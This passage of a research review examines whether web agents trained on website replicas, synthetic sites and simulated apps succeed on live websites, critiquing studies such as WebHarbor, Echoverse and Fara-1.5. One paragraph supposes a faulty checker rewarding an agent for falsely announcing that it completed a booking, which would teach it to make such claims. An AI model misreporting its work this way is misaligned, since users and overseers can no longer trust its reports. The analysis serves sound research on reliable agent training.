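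The judge can read the verifier's code and decision, so its verdicts aren't independent of the verifier's. In those 28 or so cases, the judge passed the attempt despite having access to the verifier's decision to fail it. It may have been right to do so, but only a person checking the attempts could establish how often. If at least one of the two was right about each attempt, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is between about 86% and 96%.

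*WebHarbor* also chose its test tasks partly by whether the verifier and an agent judge agreed. It ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,230 candidate tasks and kept only tasks on which the two methods agreed about most attempts. It also kept at most two tasks per site, so not all of the 924 excluded tasks were difficult to grade. Still, the two methods would probably have disagreed more often on the full set of candidates than on the selected tasks.

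## Do agents trained on copies succeed on the live web?

The most direct way to find out is to train two agents from the same starting point, one on copies and one on live websites, and compare them on live tasks. *WebHarbor*, published in November 2026, comes closest to this experiment. OpenWebRL's developers had prepared a small model with imitation learning and then trained it on live websites. *WebHarbor* trained the same prepared model on copies instead. The agent trained on copies scored higher on both live benchmarks, but the two agents' scores come from different tests.

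### Building 153 replicas

Fifty-seven volunteers from 26 institutions spent about five months building the replicas, which cover every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Nobody could copy all of Amazon or YouTube, so the team built only what a chosen set of tasks required. One task on the Airbnb replica is to compare the two cheapest cultural tours in New York and book the cheaper one for three people. To support this task, the replica needs several tours with prices and age limits, a booking form, and an account that saves the booking.

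A coding agent first explores the live site in a real browser and records its layout, web addresses and images. It then writes a working copy with its own database and attempts every task there. When it reaches a missing page or a form that does nothing, it adds what is missing, resets the copy and restarts the task.

Coding agents overlook faults that people notice easily. In a pilot with 26 sites, the team found visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, in 13 sites and broken or shallow features in 14. Reviewers therefore compare each replica with the original and complete every task, and the coding agent fixes what they report. Each replica goes through two or three rounds of review, which take one to two hours apiece, so the whole collection needed 300 to 900 hours of review.

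The average replica has 37 pages and 1,320 images, while the sites released with CUA-GYM average 14 pages and less than one image. Images matter to an agent that works from screenshots, although these counts measure size rather than accuracy. About 32% of the 3,518 tasks require a login and 36% change stored data, both of which are rare in live benchmarks.

### The same method on copies and live sites

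The team reused most of OpenWebRL's method, including its learning algorithm, browser actions and GPT-4.1 judge, but trained the agent on 2,288 tasks across 123 website replicas. OpenWebRL's agent had trained on a similar number of tasks across 704 live websites. The team held out all 15 WebVoyager replicas and 15 others from training.

| 4-billion-parameter agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
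|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% |
| After imitation (shared starting point) | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on live websites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% |

The replica-trained agent leads by 7.1 points on WebVoyager and 3.4 on Online-Mind2Web, and scores more than 20 points above the starting point on both. Its WebVoyager gains can't have come from memorising copies of the test sites, because it never trained on them.

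Both agents started from the same model, which had already learned to imitate 412 successful attempts on live websites, so even the agent trained on copies had some experience of real pages.

### How much of the lead is real?

*WebHarbor* tested only the last agent in the table under its own rules and took the other scores from Yang and colleagues. Its score for the replica-trained agent leaves out invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. Yang and colleagues count such attempts as failures in their official scores, although they used a paid browser service to reduce blocking. *WebHarbor*'s training appendix describes how the team matched the starting model, algorithm and reward, but it mentions no new live test of the rival agent.

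The live-trained agent completed 201 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks (67.0%) and failed 99. If about 15 of those failures were invalid attempts, leaving them out would raise its score to 70.4% and erase the other agent's lead. Erasing the lead on WebVoyager would require about 52 of its 154 failures to be invalid. When Yang and colleagues inspected failures from runs without the browser service, about half were due to access and other website problems. The service should have prevented many of these, but it is quite plausible that 15 remained among the 99, and less likely that they made up a third of the WebVoyager failures.

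The exclusions also make the replica-trained agent's 70.4% score less precise. Bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in the team's experiments, so the score may be based on only about 186 tasks. The standard error of the 3.4-point difference would then be about 4.3 points, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. The WebVoyager lead is almost three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

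But the WebVoyager tests differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues used the 595-task version with GPT-4o as the judge, while *WebHarbor* describes the 643-task version and used GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also supplied the training rewards, which may have inflated the replica-trained agent's score. On Online-Mind2Web, where both teams used o4-mini as the judge, the lead is half as large. *WebHarbor* also describes a judge for the shopping benchmark DeepShop but reports no scores on it.

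Three agents, presumably the starting model and the two trained ones, all had valid attempts at the same 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. On the 128 of those tasks that were lookups, the replica-trained agent beat the starting model by 15.1 points, or about 19 tasks. This gain is smaller than the 23.4 points in the table, but it is still good evidence that practice on copies improved performance on live websites. *WebHarbor* doesn't give the live-trained agent's score on these tasks, though the team apparently had the data. That score would show much more clearly which kind of training worked better.

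### What else differed in training

Even identical tests wouldn't isolate the effect of practising on copied pages, because the agents also had different step limits in training. The replica-trained agent could take up to 50 steps per attempt, while the live-trained agent was limited to 15 at first and 30 later. When Yang and colleagues changed only the step limits in their own experiments, the WebVoyager score changed by 7.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the two agents. Fast, reliable replicas make long attempts more practical, so the higher limit could reasonably be counted as an advantage of using copies, but it doesn't show that agents learn as much from copied pages as from real ones.

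The replica-trained agent also trained for 100 rounds instead of 140. At 48 groups of five attempts per round, it learned from 24,000 attempts, compared with at most 33,600 for the live-trained agent. If anything, its smaller amount of training counts in favor of the replicas.

The training tasks differed too. Many of the replica tasks involve logging in, making bookings or changing settings, while the live-trained agent mostly practised looking things up. Practice on longer and more varied tasks might also improve an agent's lookups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sites from the effect of the tasks.

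The agents' familiarity with the test sites is also hard to compare. Apart from the WebVoyager sites, every site in the collection comes from Online-Mind2Web, so all 123 training replicas are copies of that benchmark's sites. They make up 84% of the 147 replicas built for the benchmark. The team left the benchmark's tasks out of training, but the agent could still learn where each site's menus and filters are. The live-trained agent may have had a similar advantage, because Yang and colleagues removed the benchmark's tasks from training but not all of its sites.

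Finally, the team trained only one model and ran each method once. Reinforcement learning results can vary noticeably between runs, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain if the experiment were repeated. The results make it likely that copies can rival live websites for training on lookup tasks, but they are weak evidence that copies are better.

### The reverse test

*WebHarbor* also tested the agents on 226 tasks from WebArena, whose self-hosted sites neither agent had trained on. This comparison is much cleaner because the sites don't block agents and WebArena's own programs check the results. The team ran the tasks both in the usual version, where the agent starts logged in, and in one where it receives a username and password and has to log in itself.

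The table also includes results for the 306 test tasks on *WebHarbor*'s own replicas, scored by the verifier and by the agent judge. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Agent | WebArena, logged in | WebArena, must log in | Replicas, verifier | Replicas, agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 24.5 |
| After imitation | 26.1 | 21.2 | 29.1 | 35.5 |
| Then trained on live websites | 20.4 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 25.7 |
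| Then trained on replicas | 28.8 | 26.1 | 30.0 | 41.5 |

Live training lowered the WebArena score from 26.1% to 20.4%, a loss of about 13 tasks. This erased roughly two-thirds of the gain from imitation. The agent did worst on the forum, where it completed two of 26 tasks instead of six, while its score on the code-hosting site didn't change. Training on replicas raised the overall score to 28.8%, only about six tasks above the starting point, but the difference between the replica-trained and live-trained agents is statistically significant.

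The live-trained agent may have learned habits that suit lookups, such as finishing quickly once it has found an answer. Its attempts became much shorter during training, but tasks that change an account often need further steps and a check that the change took effect. It may also have forgotten skills it didn't practise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Logging in was less of an obstacle for the replica-trained agent than for the starting model. When the agents had to log in themselves, its lead grew from 2.7 to 4.9 points. The one large exception was the forum, where it fell from seven completed tasks to one.

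WebArena has stable pages and user accounts, so it resembles the replicas more than it resembles the live web. The result shows that training on live websites also transfers poorly when it consists mainly of lookups. Neither live benchmark tests whether the replica-trained agent could manage accounts on live websites.

The results on the team's own replicas are less encouraging. Training on replicas raised the success rate over imitation by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks, when the verifier scored the results, and by 6.0 points when the agent judge did. The gap between the two scores grew from 6.4 points to 11.5, perhaps because the judge that supplied the training reward couldn't check the database for unwanted changes. By the verifier's stricter measure, the replica-trained agent outperforms the live-trained one mostly because live training lowered the success rate.

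### Imitating attempts on copies of four sites

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (June 2026) tested whether training on copies of particular sites transfers to the originals. They built replicas of four WebVoyager sites: Allrecipes, Apple, the code-hosting site GitHub, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A coding agent wrote the replicas from recordings of people using the originals, and people usually reviewed them three to five times.

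GPT-5.4 then carried out tasks on the replicas, and automatic checks kept only attempts that were correct and efficient and that asked the user before taking irreversible steps. Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, learned to imitate these attempts through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without reinforcement learning. It then tried the WebVoyager tasks on the live sites.

For comparison, Awadallah and colleagues trained the same model on a small number of attempts from other sites, enough for it to learn to operate the browser software. The table gives success rates on the live sites in per cent.

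| Training data | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Other sites and replicas of these four | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Full Fara-1.5 training data | 96.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

Scores rose on all four sites, and the combined score rose by ten points. The replicas differed from the originals in layout, advertisements, loading times and changing content, so the model must have learned something that works despite these differences.

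It is less clear how much of the gain came from the replicas' resemblance to the test sites. The second model had more training data than the first, and extra attempts on any well-built sites might have helped. A stronger control would have added the same number of attempts on replicas of unrelated sites. Awadallah and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same number of attempts from the four live sites, so the experiment doesn't measure how much performance was lost by using copies.

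Imitation may also transfer more easily than reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 had already learned a good deal about how websites work, and its attempts on a replica probably reflected this. The smaller model copied those attempts without exploring the replica on its own. An agent trained by reinforcement learning explores, so it can learn flaws in the replica, such as that the right product always comes first or that a form accepts an empty field. The ten-point gain is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning on the same four replicas would teach an agent such flaws.

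Awadallah and colleagues also found a weakness similar to the one in the reverse test. Their earlier model, Fara-7B, was trained on attempts on the open internet and completed only 18.8% of tasks on six synthetic sites, including an email service and a calendar. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model, whose training data included attempts on those sites, completed 71.8%. The two models also differ in size, starting model and much of their other training data, so the whole difference can't be attributed to practice on the synthetic sites.

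### Reinforcement learning on rebuilt applications

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) makes a comparison similar to *WebHarbor*'s, but with applications. Coding models rebuild real applications as lightweight web environments and add programs that check the result. On held-out real-world tasks, agents trained in these environments outperformed the untrained model by 14.54% and agents trained with reinforcement learning on the real applications by 3.27%. The rebuilt versions responded ten times faster and saved more than $28,000 per pass through the training tasks.

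Better scoring could explain the 3.27% lead from training on the copies, even if the copied screens were slightly worse for practice than the originals. In the rebuilt applications, a program could check exactly what the agent had done, while training on the real ones relied on less reliable visual evidence.

Neither comparison ran the same tasks on the copy and the original, so neither measures how much a trained agent's performance drops when it moves from one to the other. *MobileGym* (2026) trained an agent with GRPO in simulated phone apps, then tested it on the same 59 tasks in the simulator and on a real phone. The trained agent's success rates differed by 3.8 percentage points between the two, and the untrained model's by 1.7.

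These gaps are small, but they come from a selected part of a 256-task test. The developers left out 189 tasks that both models nearly always failed in the simulator, since those tasks showed no training gain that could transfer. They also ran each task only once on the real phone, and 3.8 points is about two tasks out of 59. They call the result an "existence proof" that skills learned in the simulator can transfer to a real device, and it supports little more than that.

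A company that owns the real service may not need a copy. In *AliyunConsoleAgent*, Rong, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested an agent in Alibaba Cloud's console, the website where customers manage their servers. Scripts prepared a test account before each attempt and cleaned it up afterwards, and the company's audit logs showed whether the agent had succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 56.9% after imitation learning to 63.5%. This shows that the owner of a real site can give it the resets and exact checks that usually require a copy, though the experiment didn't measure transfer.

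### Is the gap smaller than in robotics?

The term "sim-to-real" comes from robotics, where policies that work in simulation often fail on real robots. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller on the web, provided a copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions and how its state changes.

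There is good reason to expect agents trained on copies of websites to succeed on the live web, because websites are software. If a copy's filter follows the same rules as the original's and has the same products to work on, it returns the same results. By contrast, a robot simulator can only approximate friction, weight and the view from a camera, and small errors can make a hand miss its target. In *RoboStep* (2026), robot policies trained in reconstructed scenes succeeded 36.8% of the time in simulation and 25.0% on the real robot, averaged over four tasks.

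Chae and colleagues support this argument with an experiment on sites from WebArena, which stood in for live websites. Their system, VeriEnv, had a coding agent clone the sites, and agents then trained only on the clones. These agents improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that practises on the original sites and relies on a judge model. But the original sites were scripted, with fixed content and no bot detection, so the experiment shows only that skill can carry over from one scripted site to another that works in much the same way.

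Chae and colleagues separately trained two small models on clones of 97 other sites and tested them on 220 live Online-Mind2Web tasks, after removing tasks on sites that blocked agents. Qwen3-4B rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 11.4% to 24.5%. That is about 16 and 29 more tasks completed, on sites the models hadn't trained on. The models learned by imitating their own successful attempts, which is close to the method used in WebGym, but Chae and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to future work. The live test shows a benefit from training, but they don't report results on equivalent tasks in the clones, so the difference between cloned and live performance can't be measured.

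Their argument also depends on faithful clones, and the clones often weren't faithful. The coding agent failed to produce a usable clone for 39 of 136 websites. When graduate students examined a sample of the finished clones, search worked in 81% of cases and the checking programs judged the outcome correctly in 76%. Many of the checking errors came from resets that didn't restore the same data, a fault that Chae and colleagues say they can detect and fix. Sites built around videos or documents were harder to copy, and they suggest using placeholder files for such sites.

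*WebHarbor* put far more effort into review but still had to replace interactive maps and live price displays with approximations or fixed images. It acknowledges that copies can't fully capture changing content, personalized pages, access restrictions or connections to outside services, and warns that good results on copies don't guarantee good or safe behavior on live websites.

How much success an agent loses on the live web depends on which of these conditions it meets. In *RoboStep*, policies lost about a third of their success rate when moved from simulation to the real robot. GPT-5.1 lost a quarter of its success rate between *WebHarbor*'s copies and the live WebVoyager sites, while Orchard-4B lost 6%. The comparison is rough, because the robot policies had trained in simulation and GPT-5.1 had not trained on the copies. Still, it gives little support for a general claim that the gap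 is much smaller on the web than in robotics.

Change over time is also a more common problem for web agents than for robots. The weight of a cup and the friction of a table stay much the same from month to month, but a website's owner can redesign it overnight, so even a perfect copy is accurate only for the version its builders saw. Training on one old design can even make a model worse at a newer one, as Ishmam and Marino found with imitation learning.

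## What makes training on a copy carry over?

Training on scripted sites has raised live scores by very different amounts. *WebHarbor*'s agent gained 21 points on WebVoyager through reinforcement learning on replicas, while Pandya and colleagues' agent gained about five through imitation on synthetic websites. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the sites probably matter too. Training may carry over better if the sites behave like real ones, if there are many kinds of them, and if the rewards are correct.

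Researchers have come closest to isolating the effect of correct rewards. Most of the evidence on realistic behaviour and variety comes from imitation-learning experiments that changed several things at once. Li and colleagues note that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but ways to measure its fidelity and diversity remain under-researched.

Much of the evidence comes from Echoverse, which Pandya and colleagues at Microsoft published in July 2026. They built twelve "worlds", each with a synthetic website, tasks and a verifier. The websites are working sites, unlike the pages that a world model predicts. Ten imitate a whole kind of application, such as email, online banking or holiday rentals, and two give practice with a single type of control. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model learned to imitate the 21,009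 attempts that passed.

Imitation raised the model's average success rate on test tasks in these worlds from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. The gain on WebVoyager was about a sixth as large. Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks covered, since their worlds mostly train the model on tasks behind a login, while the live benchmarks mostly involve finding public information.

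### Sites where actions have consequences

Suppose an agent has to book a flat for three people from 12 to 15 May. On a shallow site, it can open a listing, click "Book" and reach a confirmation page, whatever dates and number of guests it enters. On a deep site, the dates determine which flats are free, the number of guests affects which are suitable, and the database records the booking as the agent made it. If the agent does not change the number of guests, it books for one person and the attempt fails.

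Pandya and colleagues define a site's depth by the tasks it supports. A rental site without gift cards is deep enough if no task involves them, but a booking form that can't set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages the site has. GPT-5.4 took nearly 34 actions on average in its successful attempts on EchoStay, their own rental site.

To test the effect of depth, they built shallow and deep worlds for two WebVoyager sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. They trained one copy of the 9-billion-parameter model to imitate attempts from the shallow worlds and another to imitate attempts from the deep ones, without reinforcement learning. Both models then attempted the WebVoyager tasks on the live sites. The table gives their success rates.

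| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 48% |
| Shallow worlds | 75% | 48% |
| Deep worlds | 85% | 65% |

The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so a gain of 17 points is about six tasks. The standard error is about 11 points, so the gain could be due to chance. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site on average, so the five-point changes on Allrecipes are probably two tasks each. Pandya and colleagues conclude that training in a shallow world can be worse than no training, without estimating how much depth helps, but a loss of two tasks is weak evidence even for that.

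The attempts offer some evidence of how depth might help. With deep training, the agent used up its 100 actions on nine Hugging Face tasks, down from 15, and got stuck in loops less often. On an easy site, an agent can repeat a useless click and still finish, so training there does little to teach it to recognize when a click has had no effect.

But the tasks also differed. Those in the shallow worlds were short and self-contained, while those in the deep worlds had early choices that affected later steps. The gain may therefore have come from practising longer tasks rather than from more realistic sites. Pandya and colleagues describe the two sets of attempts as comparable in size but not matched. If the number of attempts was similar, the deep set probably also gave the model more steps to imitate.

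Realistic appearance may matter less than realistic behaviour. Kar and colleagues' agents did about as well on live websites, or better, when trained on invented sites instead of recordings, even though recordings show real pages exactly.

### More attempts or more kinds of site?

Pandya and colleagues also increased the number of imitated attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 while keeping the mix of worlds the same. Success in the training worlds continued to rise slowly, but live scores stayed roughly flat. The WebVoyager score rose from 54.8% to 55.6%, while the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%, a drop of about nine tasks that could be due to chance. This is fairly clean evidence that, beyond a certain point, imitating more attempts on the same sites does little to improve performance on live ones.

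The evidence that more worlds help is weaker. The WebVoyager score rose steadily as the number of worlds increased from two to twelve. Pandya and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on diversity rather than volume, but they don't report the same trend for Online-Mind2Web.

They also don't say whether they kept the total number of attempts fixed as they added worlds. The full set has about 1,750 attempts per world, so two worlds would supply about 3,500, and at that level live scores were still improving with more attempts. If adding worlds also added attempts, some of the gain credited to variety may have come from extra practice.

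Another possibility is that each new world made the training more similar to some of the test sites. When Pandya and colleagues added their code-hosting world to an earlier, smaller mix, the model's score on the live GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. That difference is probably only about two tasks, but training on a code-hosting world is an obvious way to improve on GitHub. An agent can gain from such coverage without improving on kinds of site it hasn't trained on.

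### One control in a hundred forms

An agent may find the right flat on a rental site and then get stuck on an unfamiliar calendar. Training on another rental site would add only one more calendar, so Pandya and colleagues built a world devoted to date pickers. It has six kinds of picker on 100 sets of pages, in six visual styles. The tasks can require some reasoning, such as working out that the last Thursday of January 2026 is the 29th and selecting it. For testing, they held out ten other kinds of picker, including scroll wheels, timelines and pickers for financial quarters.

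A second world does the same for search filters, using 20 kinds in training and holding out nine panels that are more complicated. The table shows percentage success rates for models that imitated attempts from one or both worlds.

| Test | Base model | Trained on date pickers | Trained on filters | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar kinds | 60.0 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 83.5 |
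| Date pickers, new kinds | 34.0 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Filters, familiar kinds | 76.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Filters, new kinds | 62.8 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

Training on both worlds raised the score by 23.5 points on familiar kinds of date picker and by 23.3 points on new ones, though the new kinds remained harder. Pandya and colleagues take the similar gains as a sign that the model had learned a general rule rather than specific layouts.

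What the model learned may not have been specific to dates, though. Training on filters alone raised the score on new date pickers by 16.7 points, close to the 20 points from training on date pickers alone. Some of the filters involve choosing a date, which may explain part of the gain. The model may also have become better at operating unfamiliar forms in general, or at working with pages made by this system.

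The model trained on both worlds scored 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web without training on the benchmark's sites, compared with 29.5% for the base model. The difference is about 14 of the 300 tasks, or 1.3 times its standard error, so it is suggestive at best. Still, a gain would make sense, because more than half of Operator's errors on that benchmark involved filters and sorting. The model trained on all twelve worlds scored 37.2% under the same conditions, so the two narrow worlds produced more than half of the full gain.

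These results don't isolate the effect of variety either. Doing so would require a comparison model trained to imitate the same number of attempts on a single kind of date picker.

### How far does the analogy with robotics go?

Roboticists have long used variety to make up for inaccurate simulators. In domain randomization, they change the simulator's settings at random from one attempt to the next. The objects might be heavier, the floor more slippery, the light dimmer or the camera slightly lower. Let J(π, ξ) be the average reward that policy π earns when the simulator has settings ξ. Ordinary training maximises J(π, ξ₀) for one fixed choice of settings, ξ₀. Domain randomization instead maximises the average over a range of settings P:

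E_{ξ∼P}[J(π, ξ)]

A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, as long as real conditions fall within or near that range.

The same reasoning applies to a web page. Suppose an agent could learn either to click the third item in a menu, which always works in one layout but never in nine others, or to read the labels, which works 90% of the time in every layout. If the agent trains only on the first layout, clicking the third item earns more reward (100% against 90%). If it trains on all ten equally, clicking the third item succeeds only 10% of the time, so training favours reading the labels.

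The date-picker world applies this idea to one control, but its 100 sets of pages are fixed, so an agent could in principle memorise them. Researchers could also randomise colours, wording, loading delays and pop-ups without changing the agent's goal. Training Ishmam and Marino's model to imitate attempts on five versions of a site improved its performance on a sixth, though extra practice may explain much of the gain.

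The analogy with robotics fails where websites vary in ways nobody can list in advance. A roboticist can measure a few floors and choose a range of friction that covers most of them. Website designs have no comparable range, and a calendar widget built next year may work differently from any in the training sites. Bot detection is even harder to randomise, because the site reacts to the agent and its owner may change the rules to keep agents out.

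Random changes can also break a website. A redesigned form may lose its submit button, or its new wording may make the verifier's answer wrong. Each variation therefore needs checking, because training on many varied but unchecked sites could be worse than training on a few reliable ones.

### How a broken site teaches the wrong behaviour

Pandya and colleagues found such a fault on EchoStay. The guest-number control didn't work properly for the agent, so the agent could fill in everything else correctly and still be unable to make the right booking. Fixing the control raised the share of these bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In their messaging world, the verifier no longer matched the site's data, and correcting the verifier raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

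Suppose the control for setting the number of guests does nothing on the copy, and every booking is for one person. Bookings for one guest still succeed whether or not the agent uses the control. The agent therefore has no reason to use it and may leave the default number in place on a live site. Pandya and colleagues warn that agents can learn from faults like this to avoid features that work elsewhere.

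If the task asks for three guests, it is impossible, so every attempt fails and the agent learns nothing as long as the checker grades correctly. But if the checker passes one attempt because the agent falsely announced that it had made the booking, the update makes such announcements more likely.

A model trained and tested on the old version of EchoStay scored 16.2%. After Pandya and colleagues repaired EchoStay and revised its tasks, a model trained to imitate attempts on the new version scored 38.5% on that version. The repairs may explain much of the increase, but the tests differed, so the comparison can't show how much better the second model learned.

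### Repairing 500 websites

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers had a language model write 500 synthetic websites, including shops, banks and government services. The sites looked plausible but averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. A set of programs and language models then found and repaired defects, raising that share to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed a sample of the repaired tasks themselves, 91.7% worked.

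One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The unrepaired shop listed the mouse at $24.99 but showed $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart. No agent could have succeeded, because the checking program required an order and the shop had no way to place one.

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, using PPO. The agents aren't language models. Each is a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters, which reads a page's code and chooses from a list of possible actions. In the full method, the agent earns a reward at every step:

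r = success + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (rejected update) − 0.01

Success is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. Progress is the weighted share of the task's conditions that are met, according to the site's stored data. A rejected update is a change that would break the site's rules. The last term is a small penalty for each step.

The mouse task has five conditions, including visiting the right product and having it in the cart. If all five count equally, adding the mouse to the cart earns a reward of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09. In the unrepaired shop, where the button doesn't update the cart, the same correct click earns −0.01, the same as an aimless click.

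The table shows the agents' success rates, in per cent, on three benchmarks they hadn't trained on. The WebArena test used 180 tasks that an agent can do from the page's code alone.

| Training sites and reward | WebArena-compatible tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward for success only | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

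The full method beat training on unrepaired sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points. These gains combine the effects of the repairs and the extra rewards for progress. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the agent trained on unrepaired sites also received the extra rewards. If it was rewarded only for success, the repairs alone added 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++ are well beyond the reported margins of error. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena amounts to about four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

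All three benchmarks are scripted, so they don't show whether repaired sites prepare an agent better for live ones. The repairs also nearly doubled the number of tasks the agent could learn from. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more usable practice, and simply deleting the impossible tasks might have achieved part of it.

To isolate the effect of each type of defect more cleanly, Zhang and colleagues took repaired sites, put back one type at a time and trained an agent on each version. Missing submit buttons, unreachable forms and impossible success conditions lowered success on new synthetic sites the most. Faulty content, such as placeholder text or invalid prices, was the most common problem but often did little harm, so working functions matter more for training than realistic content.

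### Checking attempts for a model to imitate

Language models might respond differently from a tiny network that starts with no knowledge of the web. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the checks used to build training tasks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Their agents work on simulated personal computers, where they can run commands, call other software and operate a browser. These computers include *WebHarbor*'s replicas of the 15 WebVoyager sites.

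Each task normally has to pass five checks. Wang and colleagues left out one check at a time, generated new tasks, and trained the model to imitate a larger model's successful attempts. The table shows the trained model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web's live tasks.

| Checks on the training tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.4% |
| All five checks | 38.5% |
| Without requiring the verifier and two judge models to agree | 29.1% |
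| Without testing whether a judge keeps its verdict when told it is wrong | 31.4% |
| Without confirming that the task starts out unfinished | 33.2% |
| Without removing tasks that are too easy | 39.1% |
| Without requiring at least one successful attempt | 44.9% |

Removing the agreement check erased most of the gain from training, which is the best evidence so far that correct checking matters on live websites. But removing the check that a task is solvable raised the live score by 6.4 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with reinforcement learning on synthetic sites.

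The difference in training method may explain this. Imitation uses only attempts that the checker has passed, so an impossible task normally supplies no example and does little damage. A wrongly passed attempt does more damage, because the model learns to copy a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the agent also spends time on impossible tasks and may lose reward for every step it takes on them.

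The individual figures are uncertain. Each version had newly generated tasks, and the live test left out sites that blocked the agent, so the scores may not all cover the same tasks. Averaged over this test and three others, the version with all five checks did best.

### What reinforcement learning added

Pandya and colleagues followed imitation with reinforcement learning in five of their worlds, on 353 tasks. Besides the verifier's score for the whole attempt, a judge model gave each step a 1 if the action had a useful effect and a 0 if it was, for example, a repeated or useless click. Their version of GRPO calculates an advantage for each step:

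A_step = R_attempt + R_step − mean

The mean covers every step of all eight attempts at the task. In a failed attempt, a click that opened the right listing therefore gets an advantage one point higher than a click that did nothing, whereas standard GRPO would penalise both equally.

The success rate on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about 11 or 12 tasks. These scores came only from the verifier, so the agent couldn't have raised them just by learning to get higher step scores from the judge. But the agent was tested in the same five worlds it was trained in. Pandya and colleagues didn't run it on live websites, so all of Echoverse's live results come from imitation learning.

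Wang and colleagues tested their agents on live websites after reinforcement learning. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% on Online-Mind2Web after imitation and reinforcement learning, about seven points more than after imitation alone. Their 35-billion-parameter model rose from 69.6% before training to 80.8% after both stages.

When the larger model was trained with reinforcement learning without imitation learning first, it scored 66.3%, slightly below its starting score. Before training, it had succeeded in only 5.7% of attempts at tasks of this kind, so it had few full rewards to learn from at first. The same approach did raise its score on WebArena's self-hosted sites, though, from 53.5% to 58.0%.
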